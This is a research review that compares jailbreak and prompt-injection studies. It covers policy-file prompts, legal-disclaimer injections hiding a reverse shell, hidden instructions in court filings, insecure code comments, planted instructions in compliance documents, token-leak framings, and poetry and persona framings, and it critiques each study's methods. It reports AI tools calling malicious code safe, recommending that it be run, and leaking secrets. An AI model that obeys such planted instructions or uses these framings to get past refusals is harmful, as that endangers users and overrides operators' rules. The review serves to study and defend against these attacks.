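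Attacks from separate papers are hard to compare, so in *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks as working programs. They ran all of them on ten models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, with the same AdvBench requests and the same judge. One category in their classification, "formal wrappers", covers attacks that present a request as code, a specification or a template. The models still differed sharply in how well they resisted, and attacks that worked on one model often failed on another. This agrees with the opposite weaknesses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and it means a wrapper's success on one model is a poor predictor of its success on another.

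Before running the common test, Fang and colleagues checked each rebuilt attack under the conditions of its original paper. The new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, so published rates do not seem exaggerated overall. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. A small difference, such as the two points that CodeJailbreaker gained on gaps in code, could disappear when someone else repeats the experiment, but GPT-3.5's jump of more than 90 points with unfinished code and GPT-4o's jump of 79 points with a draft to edit would not.

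## Demonstrations and incidents with policy files, legal text and workplace documents

The experiments with code, drafts and research papers counted both failures and successes. Much of the evidence on policy files and legal text comes instead from demonstrations, in which a security company shows that an attack worked, and from incidents, in which someone finds an attack in real use. Either kind of evidence can establish that something happened, and one well-documented success refutes a claim that a model never answers a certain request.

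Neither demonstrations nor incidents can establish how often a document format gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. If an attack works on average once in 20 attempts, someone who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success to publish, and readers may never hear of the failures. Incidents tend to undercount successful attacks, because the ones that come to light are mostly those that somebody caught. A demonstration also can't show why an attack worked unless the demonstrators ran it again with parts removed.

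### Prompts that resemble policy files

In April 2025 HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published an attack called Policy Puppetry. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts written to resemble the files in which developers set out what a program may do, in formats such as XML and JSON. The attack was meant to make a model mistake the prompt for a policy and follow it instead of its own rules.

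The researchers list 21 models from eight developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, and mark the attack as effective on every one. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro needed "minor adjustments" to the request. The list gives no success rates, so a "yes" could mean that the attack worked 95% of the time or only once. The researchers also don't state how many requests they tried on each model, how many attempts each request took, or how they decided that a response was harmful.

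The results also can't show that the policy format mattered. The prompt that worked on all the models combined the format with role play in a fictional scene and, for some requests, a simple encoding that swaps letters for digits. It also told models not to use the usual wording of refusals, a technique Wei and colleagues had found effective without any policy file. HiddenLayer published no results for the same prompt without the policy, but did report that the prompt need not be in XML or any particular policy language. This flexibility counts against the simplest form of mismatched generalisation, in which one unfamiliar file format gets past safety training, but any of the prompt's other elements could still explain the result.

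In a simpler demonstration without the fictional scene, the researchers instructed a healthcare chatbot to refuse all requests for medical advice, then used a policy-style prompt to get it to write a treatment plan. Developers don't generally train models to refuse to discuss treatments, so the prompt only had to override a rule set by the chatbot's operator, which is easier than overcoming safety training.

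McCauley and colleagues conclude that models can't monitor themselves and need additional security tools, such as HiddenLayer's own platform. The company therefore had a commercial reason to stress how widely the attack worked, although that doesn't make its examples false. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* repeated the company's results without adding a test, so the press coverage is not independent evidence.

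Developers have since replaced the models on the list. Fang and colleagues found that jailbreaks often fail to transfer from one model to another, so the uniform successes from April 2025 are weak evidence about any model in use now.

### Instructions inside legal disclaimers

Pangea, another seller of AI security tools, tested legal text in 2025. Its *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* describes LegalPwn, a prompt injection in which the user asks a model to review a code file. The file contains a *reverse shell*, which gives an outsider control of the computer that runs it, and a comment telling the model to call the code safe.

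In the control case, the comment held only that instruction, and all 12 models flagged the code as malicious. When Pangea put the same instruction behind legal text, such as a copyright notice or terms of service, several models called the code safe. According to TechTalks' *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety*, the models that failed included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Llama Guard 4 resisted in every test. Llama Guard is a guard model, so its result is weak evidence of how an assistant would review the file.

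LegalPwn is more informative than Policy Puppetry because it included a control, in which the instruction failed without the legal text. But the legal notices also contained orders not to mention them and to carry out whatever came next. A comment giving those two orders in everyday English might have worked equally well, and Pangea would have needed to test one to show that the legal language made the difference.

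Pangea marks each attack as a success or a failure and gives no rates. It is also inconsistent about the effect of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions from whoever runs an application. In one place it writes that an ordinary system prompt about code review helped Grok 4 and made no difference to the other models, and in another that the same prompt made some models worse. A stronger system prompt that put the safety of the code above the user's wishes stopped all but one of the attacks. Pangea then tried a more elaborate instruction that used humour and misdirection, and GPT-4o followed it despite the stronger prompt.

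The attack also worked on two coding tools. GitHub Copilot described the malicious file as a simple calculator, and Google's Gemini CLI recommended running the reverse shell. Pangea's own product, AI Guard, caught every attack. The company reports no test of AI Guard on harmless files with genuine copyright notices, so the results don't show how often it raises false alarms.

Newer models seem much harder to influence with simple injections. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents that contained hidden instructions. The instructions had almost no effect on most frontier models, but they raised scores from older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to wordy instructions at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers. Grading a paper is a different task from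 reviewing code, so these trials don't show whether LegalPwn would still work.

### Hidden text in court filings

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer used tiny white type to hide an instruction in a motion filed in a Connecticut court. The instruction was for any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Someone at the court noticed odd white space on the page and found the text.

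No AI system is known to have obeyed the hidden text in the plaintiff's filings. In the decision of 6 August, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, the judge stated that the text affected none of the court's rulings, because no AI tool there reviews what the parties submit. The plaintiff claimed to have been auditing the court's AI systems. The judge didn't believe this, partly because the plaintiff kept hiding messages in later filings, and ordered the plaintiff to file on paper from then on.

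404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. 404 Media ran a single trial and did not test a clean copy of the motion for comparison. A weak motion might lose with or without the hidden text, and a model's account of what influenced it is not strong evidence.

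Courts in Brazil had already dealt with similar filings, some of them aimed at AI tools that the courts use. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, punished two lawyers for hiding instructions in a petition. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* calls the ruling the first public precedent of its kind in Brazil. The instructions targeted Galileu, an AI tool used by the labour courts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* records that Galileu reportedly detected them. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) is confusing on this point. It calls the tool "intentionally misled" but also reports that the court detected the manipulation, and it identifies no changed output.

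Two later OECD entries are similar. *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes a case in Bahia in which Galileu again detected the attempt. *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026) mentions sanctions and investigations in Minas Gerais but doesn't establish that any tool followed the injected instructions.

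These cases are public because somebody caught them, so they don't show that the tactic always fails. A hidden instruction that slightly tilted a summary might go unnoticed. People also keep trying the tactic outside the courts. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports hidden instructions in CVs, theses and preprints. Almost all those in CVs asked the model to recommend the candidate, while one in a preprint was a trap to reveal reviewers who had used AI. These discoveries don't measure what effect the instructions had.

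The Connecticut filing also differs from a document wrapper in that its instructions, which openly addressed AI models, were invisible only to people. A wrapper can be visible to everyone, because its purpose is to change how the model treats the request.

### Insecure instructions in code comments

Several experiments from 2026 measured how AI tools respond to documents with instructions planted in them. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) describes a scenario in which a programmer copies code from a forum or a shared project without noticing a comment with instructions to do something insecure, and an AI assistant follows the comment when it completes the code.

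Researchers tested ten open-weight models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Each model completed 700 small web applications in which a comment contained a request for code with a security weakness, such as passing a visitor's input straight to a database. Each also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. Depending on the model, five automated detectors found weaknesses of at least medium severity in 77.4% to 92.3% of the completed web applications and in 1.7% to 5.1% of the completed Python tasks.

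Part of that difference came from the tasks rather than the comments. The web applications handled input from strangers, which gives a model many chances to make a dangerous mistake, while most of the ordinary tasks gave it few. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a cleaner test would keep the application fixed and change only the comment. One of the detectors also searched for patterns that could overlap with the weaknesses the comments requested. Without that detector, the rate fell to between 62% and 79% for eight models and to between 46% and 54% for the other two, still far above the rate for ordinary tasks.

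Another problem is that the prompt asked the model to complete every part of the code marked with such a comment. A model that wrote insecure code was therefore doing what its user had asked, whereas the programmer in the imagined attack doesn't know the comment is there. The study measures how readily these models carry out insecure instructions, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would follow instructions from someone other than the user.

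Following such a comment differs from answering a request that a model was trained to refuse. Insecure code looks like ordinary code, and people have good reasons to ask for it, such as teaching a security class or testing a scanner. Developers therefore can't train in a simple rule like the one against giving bomb instructions. Four of the ten models were also *base models*, which are pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, so they had little or no learned refusal for an attacker to overcome. The harm also falls on a different person, the unsuspecting user who ends up with a faulty program.

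For these reasons, a 90% rate here is not comparable to a 90% success rate for code completion as a jailbreak. The experiment is still relevant to why wrappers work. Base models produced weaknesses 86.5% of the time and instruction-tuned models 84.5%. In the three pairs that shared the same pretraining, the tuned version produced them less often, by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points. Models thus seem to learn during pretraining to carry out whatever the surrounding code calls for, as the completion explanation would predict.

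One example in the paper is closer to a document wrapper. In July 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that would let users change their own administrator settings, but wrote it when the request appeared as a comment in unfinished code. The researchers present this as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens.

### Injected text in compliance documents

Factories and importers have started using language models to turn datasheets, inspection notes and shipping lists into standard forms. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested five models on six such tasks, using invented documents. They planted an instruction to ignore the original task, leave information out, falsify a value, break the required format or leak something confidential, and placed it either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt.

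Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Success rate, all instructions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The paper calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in others, so it is unclear which version resisted so well.

The type of document mattered much less than the model. Attack success rates for the six tasks ranged only from 59.0% for customs forms to 70.4% for quality-control reports and product records. Instructions inside the document succeeded 57.0% of the time, against 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. Watson and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to text that comes last. Text in the prompt also normally comes from the user, which gives a model better reason to obey it, so the gap doesn't show that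 a document makes an instruction less persuasive.

Compliance depended heavily on what the instruction asked for. Claude obeyed 5% or fewer of the instructions of four types, but 45% of those to falsify a value, and GPT-4o obeyed every instruction to falsify a value. A correction to a figure doesn't look out of place in a datasheet, as an instruction to abandon the task would, and a careful human clerk might copy it too. In some of these cases, the model may therefore have been closer to believing a false document than to obeying an attacker.

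The researchers counted successes by searching the output for telltale text, which can count a warning as a success. In one case Claude warned that a supplier's document contained a suspicious confidential passage, but repeated the secret reference number in the warning. The number did leak, so counting this as a success is defensible, but the model had not been fooled. The paper reports 3,000 attempts, but six tasks, five documents per task, five models, two positions and five types of instruction with three versions each would make 4,500, so some combinations must have been left out.

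### Secrets presented as required fields

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, kept the goal fixed and varied the framing, which makes their experiment the most useful of the three for understanding wrappers. They gave a model a fake secret token, told it to send the token only to one trusted address, and asked it to summarise a web page containing an instruction that would send the token elsewhere. An attempt counted as successful only if the model leaked the token with the altered page but not with a clean version.

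With ten kinds of openly worded instruction, GPT-4o never leaked the token in 200 attempts. The researchers then presented the same leak as a routine part of handling data, with 20 attempts for each version:

| How the page presented the leak | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction about where to send data | 0% | 0% |
| Required login field | 0% | 85% |
| Field required by the data format | 0% | 50% |
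| Field for limiting traffic | 10% | 65% |
| Address resembling the trusted one | 40% | 100% |
| Subdomain resembling the trusted one | 70% | 100% |
| Signature for checking the data | 100% | 100% |
| Configuration value | 100% | 0% |

The version most like a form, which has a blank that the format requires, never worked on GPT-4o. The two models also had different weaknesses, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did with attack and defence papers.

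Each row tests a single web page, so a 100% rate may reflect that page more than the general approach. Across five rewordings of the signature page, GPT-4o's leak rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who could try three of those wordings would still succeed about 96% of the time. Five rewordings of the configuration page averaged 14%. But inventing a new approach was hard, as 13 new pages, each tried ten times, produced no leaks.

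In a more controlled test, Rahman and Kim kept one successful page and changed only the name of the field and the short reason given for it. GPT-4o leaked the token in all 10 attempts when the field was a signature, in 10 of 40 when it was an arbitrary identifier, and in none of 20 when it was a login credential. The words "credential" and "key" may have made the model more likely to treat the value as secret.

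Rahman and Kim conclude that GPT-4o took the planted text for part of its task. The reframing still did not work by getting past a refusal. When they removed the rule about keeping the token confidential, the model continued to ignore the openly worded instructions, and leaks with the reframed ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. The rise could be chance, since another run with the rule in place had given 40%. If the rule had been holding the model back, removing it should have made a much larger difference.

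GPT-4o mini also seems able to recognise the altered pages that make it leak the token. It leaked the token in 62.5% of the reframed attempts, but as a separate detector it flagged all 80 altered pages it saw and no clean ones. The detector's instructions described what to look for, so the 100% detection rate is probably a best case. A similar description worked for the model doing the task. A rule against transmitting the token "in any form" reduced GPT-4o's leaks to zero, but the rate rose to 48.8% when the researchers removed that phrase and kept a list of specific forbidden actions. Marking the page as untrusted data did not eliminate the leaks on the one model where they tried it.

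The reframed pages substantially raised the leak rate on five of the six models, all except Mistral 7B. However, the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 attempts with a selection of the pages. Its browsing tool, its system prompt or a newer underlying model could explain this, but the researchers could not tell which. Tests of a model through an API may therefore overstate the risk to someone using the finished product.

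### Contracts, briefs and manuals

In the largest test with complete legal documents, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, 2026) ran 11 guard models on 1,193 real contracts and then planted instructions to an AI reviewer in some of them. On the 510 contracts from a public collection, two guards raised a false alarm on every clean contract. Others flagged almost no clean contracts but missed most of the attacks.

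To find out what triggered the guards, the researchers built 504 test sentences that varied an instruction's request and its wording independently. Opening with a phrase typical of attacks on chatbots raised the scores of eight guards by between 0.46 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three already gave nearly every sentence the maximum score. Every guard's flag rate for harmful instructions was at most 28 percentage points higher than its rate for harmless ones. The difference was 98 points for Claude Opus 4.8, which was given a description of what to look for. Llama Guard had also seemed to react to the surrounding text when a request was placed in a research paper. Heimann and colleagues did not test whether a model reviewing the contracts would have obeyed the instructions.

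Other work uses legal material shorter than a full document. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a model still picks the right law when instructions are added to the facts of a criminal case, including invented authorities and imitations of an official format. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an automated jailbreak search that produced a prompt disguised as an official legal notice, which worked on GPT-4.1.

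No published experiment appears to have used a full legal brief or a technical manual as a wrapper for a request that a model would otherwise refuse. The disclaimers in LegalPwn can't substitute for one, because a disclaimer is a few sentences telling the reader what to do, so an order fits naturally in it. A brief argues a case to a judge over many pages, and a manual may contain dozens of genuine procedures much like the one an attacker wants. These features could make an embedded request easier to complete or harder to notice, but the length could also keep the model from acting on it. Results could also vary a lot between briefs or between manuals, as GPT-4o's did between physics and biology papers.

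## Controlled comparisons of form and content

A legal brief and a physics paper differ in subject, length, vocabulary and layout, any of which could explain a difference in how models respond to them. To separate the effects of form and content, a researcher has to vary one and hold the other fixed.

### The ideal experiment

Suppose the model that must never explain how to fold a paper crane is free to explain how to fold a paper boat. The ideal experiment would place both requests in the same plain question, research paper, legal notice, code file, manual and form. Within each document, only the item to fold would change. Made-up refusal rates for three of the documents show why the experiment needs the boat:

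| Document | Refuses crane | Refuses boat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 95% | 2% | 93 points |
| Form | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| Legal notice | 95% | 57% | 38 points |

With crane requests alone, the legal notice would look as safe as the plain question. The boat requests reveal that the model distinguishes the two no better in the legal notice than in the form. It has only swapped one error for another, and now refuses harmless requests instead of answering harmful ones. If R(d, c) is the refusal rate for content c in document d, the quantity to compare across documents is

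D(d) = R(d, harmful) − R(d, harmless)

A model that responded only to content would have the same large D for every document.

A request could get lost in a long document, so the researcher could add unrelated text to the plain question until it is as long as the paper. The comparison also needs to control for vagueness. A form may contain only a box labelled "steps", and a model that fills it in may be responding to the vague request rather than to the form. Each document, including the plain question, would come in one version that names the crane and another that only implies it. Every prompt would get the same number of attempts. The judge model would see only the folding steps, not the document around them.

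Each pair of requests requires 48 prompts (2 requests × 6 documents × 2 lengths × 2 degrees of openness), so 100 pairs require 4,800. That is a manageable number, but no published study appears to have combined all these comparisons.

GoalFrameBench, Farzam and colleagues' collection of prompts, has a similar structure. Some pairs of prompts share a goal and differ in framing, while others share a framing and differ in goal. However, they built it to train a jailbreak detector, not to measure how each framing affects refusals, and its printed examples are a film script and a friend seeking advice, not professional documents. They also point out that not every goal fits every framing. A model given a cake recipe in a customs form might react to the mismatch instead of the document format, so even an ideal experiment would have to leave out some combinations.

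### How openly a prompt states the request

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a study of research misconduct, provides the best control for how openly a request is worded. It tested 16 models on 270 scenarios, each in five versions. Four versions asked for help with misconduct, such as inventing data or hiding contrary evidence, each less openly than the last. The fifth asked for legitimate help in the same situation. On average, the models refused 79.4% of the most open requests, 55.5% and 45.4% of the two intermediate versions, and 28.3% of the most covert.

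That is a drop of 51 points with no change of genre. Vagueness alone could explain much of the success of a document wrapper that also makes a request less explicit. This is a problem for any study that compares a blunt question with a subtly worded document.

The openness scale does not perfectly isolate openness. A covert request to play down an inconvenient result may ask for something milder than an open request to hide it, so the goal may change along with the wording. Also, people wrote two of the four misconduct versions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the other two under instructions to make them sound more natural and action-oriented.

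In a follow-up with eight models, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, changed one feature of a request at a time:

| Change to the request | Prompts | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the action is acceptable instead of asking the model to do it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| States the facts that the output would hide or distort | 32 | 49% | 65% |
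| States what the user stands to gain | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Gives a better document as the aim, instead of misleading people | 13 | 44% | 41% |

Asking whether an action is acceptable had the largest effect, but it also changed the goal of the request. A model that replies "no, that would be misconduct" has answered the question, even if a judge model counts the reply as a refusal, so the 36-point rise in refusals doesn't measure the effect of form alone. The result is still relevant to document wrappers, because a user who sends a template with an empty box is asking the model to fill it in without asking it to judge whether it should.

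Saying that the aim was a better document made almost no difference to refusals, although with 13 prompts the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with unfinished drafts, by contrast, adding an editing task sharply raised the rate of harmful answers. Perhaps a stated wish to improve a document has much less effect than a document with details missing. The two experiments covered different kinds of harm, so the comparison is only suggestive.

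Meguimtsop and Acuna also asked the models, in separate conversations, whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct. The models answered yes for 91% of the most covert requests but refused only 33% of them when asked to do the work. For the legitimate requests, they wrongly answered yes about a quarter of the time but refused only 2%. The difference between harmful and harmless requests, D, was therefore about 66 points when the models judged the requests and 31 points when they were asked to carry them out. The models could distinguish the two kinds of request much better than their refusals suggest. GPT-4 had shown a similar gap with unfinished code and tables.

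Other evidence shows that content matters a great deal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewrote 265 refused requests for usable harmful content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts, so they were clearly not refusing the originals just because the topic was alarming.

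### Sentence patterns and the subjects they signal

Genres differ in grammar as well as layout. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied *syntactic templates*, sequences of parts of speech that recur often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle, and the right answer is "France". "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is meaningless but has much the same structure, and a model still answered "France". The model may have learned to name a country whenever a sentence has this structure and contains a city, whatever the other words mean.

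To separate grammar from meaning, Shaib and colleagues used five versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | Sentence pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Original | Original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Same | Same |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Same | Altered |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same | None |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Different | Same |

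They then *fine-tuned* OLMo-2, a family of open models, meaning that they trained it further on a small dataset of their own. The dataset contained 21,606 statements based on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work, had its own sentence pattern. The researchers tested whether the models could still supply the right fact when a prompt used a pattern from another domain. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

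| Version | Pattern from the same domain | Pattern from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the sentence pattern came from another domain, but stayed at 0.93 when antonyms replaced the key words in the same pattern. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters behaved similarly. So training can tie a sentence pattern to a subject so strongly that the meanings of the words hardly affect accuracy.

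However, the experiment made this outcome likely. The researchers worded every pattern neutrally, as a statement that one thing is associated with another, so the pattern was often the only clue to which fact they wanted. In one example, the expected answer for the United Kingdom was "London", but the model, given the pattern for countries, answered "England". This counted as wrong, although it sensibly completes the sentence.

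The antonyms did not always reverse the meaning. In one printed example, "to have a fundamental association" became "to lack a superficial detachment", where the two negatives roughly cancel out. The nonsense versions worked much less well than the Paris example suggests, with an accuracy of only 0.13 when the pattern matched.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same tendency in finished models, using tasks such as classifying the mood of a tweet. GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 0.69 on patterns from the same domain and 0.36 on patterns from other domains. But the researchers defined a model's "same domain" patterns as those with which it had already answered correctly, so the definition itself accounted for some of the gap. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on the dataset the patterns came from.

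The case study on refusals used 1,000 harmful requests and one model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The model refused 40% of the plain requests but only 2.5% when the researchers added an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises. When they replaced the instruction's words with synonyms but kept its sentence pattern, the model refused 35.7%. When they paraphrased the instruction and changed the pattern, it refused 34.9%. The sentence pattern therefore can't explain most of the drop, and the original wording must have mattered far more. The instruction also gave the model a task other than answering the request, and the researchers counted refusals, not harmful answers.

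Instructions from maths exercises instead raised the refusal rate in eight of ten comparisons, once to 78.5%. The paper nevertheless describes them as a weaker way of lowering the rate, and it marks two of the rises as falls. Adding out-of-place text is therefore not enough to get past a refusal, and it can make one more likely.

The paper is also inconsistent about which OpenAI model it tested. The abstract lists GPT-4o as a model whose refusals the method bypassed, but the case study used GPT-4o-mini with a single request, about how to do badly in a job interview. Almost all the evidence that syntactic templates defeat refusals therefore comes from one small open model.

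*Mood Matters* (2026) tested 16 safety-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that attack success depended heavily on the grammatical form of a request. The researchers attribute this to a lack of sentence variety in the post-training data, and more varied data made the models substantially more robust. These results fit mismatched generalisation well, although the grammatical forms were ordinary ways of asking for something.

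### Poems and tales

A poem has a recognisable form but no professional authority and no fields to fill in. If requests written as verse get past refusals as often as requests formatted as research papers, the papers' high success rate is poor evidence that models defer to experts.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from nine providers on 20 poems written by hand, each ending in a harmful instruction. The models gave unsafe responses 62% of the time. The paper gives no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it's unclear how much the verse contributed to that rate.

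A larger test did include prose. The researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into a poem. The average success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse, with very large differences between providers:

| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
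| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, verse lowered the rate from 2.3% to 0.6%. The title's word "universal" is therefore too strong.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may resist poems because they can't decode the metaphors, which would match GPT-3.5's trouble with Base64. The three GPT-5 models fit this idea, with poems succeeding 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5% of the time from the largest model to the smallest. OpenAI's two open-weight models show the opposite pattern, with poems succeeding 23.3% of the time on the smaller model and 8.9% on the larger.

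The study comes close to the ideal experiment because it uses the same 1,200 requests in two forms, with one attempt each. It includes no harmless poems, so a model that refused all verse would have looked perfectly safe. It also doesn't control for how explicit the requests are. The conversion instructions called for imagery, metaphor or rhythm, and a metaphor can make a request less explicit. Verse raised the success rate by 35 points in this study, but less explicit wording alone lowered refusals by 51 points in SciIntBench.

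A smaller concern is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the converted poems, was one of the three judge models and was also one of the models tested. People checked 600 of the responses and agreed strongly with the judges, so the overlap probably didn't distort the overall result much.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) used 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts to test which features of a poem lead a model to give an unsafe answer. Removing the rhyme scheme moved 5 of 30 successful poems towards refusal, and adding one to prose moved 7 of 30 refused prompts towards an unsafe answer. The researchers conclude that no single device is responsible and that irregularities have a cumulative effect. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because the sample is small and a model may answer the same prompt differently on another attempt.

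Styles less unusual than verse can also have large effects. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 styles and tested them on 16 models. This raised the requests' success rates by up to 57 percentage points, and the fearful, curious and compassionate styles worked best. None of these styles sounds like an expert, but a frightened user may seem to have a sympathetic reason for asking, so the styles may have worked partly by suggesting a purpose.

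A later paper, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), reports a 71.3% success rate for stories on 26 models. Each prompt combined cyberpunk fiction with a request for a structured literary analysis of the plot, so it resembled a professional assignment more than a poem does. The paper reports no results for the same requests asked plainly, or for the stories without the analysis, so the effects of the story and the analysis request can't be separated. The stories already contained some harmful material, and a response could have counted as a success partly because it repeated that material. A caption suggests that the 71.3% covers only the ten best prompts out of 40, though the text presents it as the overall rate.

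### Whether unfamiliar form is enough

The poetry results suggest that verse can raise the success rate fivefold without any institution or expert behind it, so a similar rise with a research paper doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to trust researchers. Mismatched generalisation could explain both rises.

But unfamiliar form can't explain why documents with the same form get different results. GPT-4o was far more vulnerable to physics papers than to biology papers with the same structure, and swapping the labels on attack and defence papers changed the success rates but left the form almost unchanged. Adding an editing task to Kim and colleagues' drafts also made a large difference, though it didn't make the drafts any more or less familiar.

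How well the harmful output suits the task also matters. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, found that GPT-5.2 failed in 97% of cases when the harmful data fitted a genuine task, 43% when the task was fabricated and 23% when the task was unrelated to the data. If requests got past refusals by being strange, the unrelated task should have worked best.

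A more promising version of the explanation is that training associates some formats with work that never calls for a refusal. Research papers, code and forms are common in training data, and nearly all of them are harmless. A model could learn to complete them without checking for harm, much as OLMo-2 learned to supply a country whenever it met a certain sentence pattern. Companies use different training data, which would explain why one document works on Claude and another on GPT-4o. However, Shaib and colleagues' maths results fit this idea poorly, because maths exercises rarely call for a refusal either, yet adding instructions from them usually made OLMo-2 refuse more.

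A direct test would write the same harmful and harmless requests in verse and in official prose, equally explicit in both. Bisconti and colleagues plan to study bureaucratic style, among other forms. If official prose and verse worked equally well on the same models, unfamiliar form would become a much better explanation.

### Stated purposes for cybersecurity tasks

The experiments described so far changed the request's wording as well as its form. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and added a short introduction about who was asking and why. The benchmark contains 430 known software vulnerabilities. For each one, a model must explain the flaw, write a demonstration that triggers it, and turn it into a working attack. Three security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker. The main analysis counts explanations and low-risk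 demonstrations as safe, and high-risk demonstrations and all working attacks as risky.

To test framings, the researchers chose 50 vulnerabilities, which gave 73 safe tasks and 77 risky ones. They ran the tasks with no introduction and with each of four introductions, which presented the user as a student doing a lab assignment, a member of a company's security team, a *penetration tester* hired by a client to attack its systems, or a researcher running a benchmark.

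Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky task with or without an introduction, but it helped with fewer safe tasks when given any of the four introductions. The student introduction had the largest effect, lowering the number from 39 to 27. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 42 of the 77 risky tasks without an introduction but only 16 with the student one, and it helped with the same number of safe tasks in both cases. The other three introductions also lowered its refusals of risky tasks.

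The results barely changed for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but two of these had little room to change. In the main experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol refused every demonstration and attack, and DeepSeek refused only five of 1,290 tasks.

The student introduction had a larger effect than the penetration tester introduction on both models that changed, although the penetration tester claimed written permission from the client and the student did not. Apparent authorisation therefore seems not to have been the most important factor. Models may associate lab assignments with harmless practice, though this explains GPT-5.6 Terra's results better than those of Claude Opus 5.5, which became more cautious.

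CyberDualEval meets more of the conditions for an ideal experiment than most studies of professional framing. It uses the same safe and risky tasks each time and states them equally openly. But it frames them with only a paragraph about the user's job, which is much less than a professional document. The introductions also differed in length and included other remarks, such as reminders about the submission format, and the researchers did not test an irrelevant paragraph for comparison. They ran each task once, so chance could explain the smallest change in Claude Opus 5.5, which was two tasks, but it is unlikely to explain the 26 extra risky tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra accepted.

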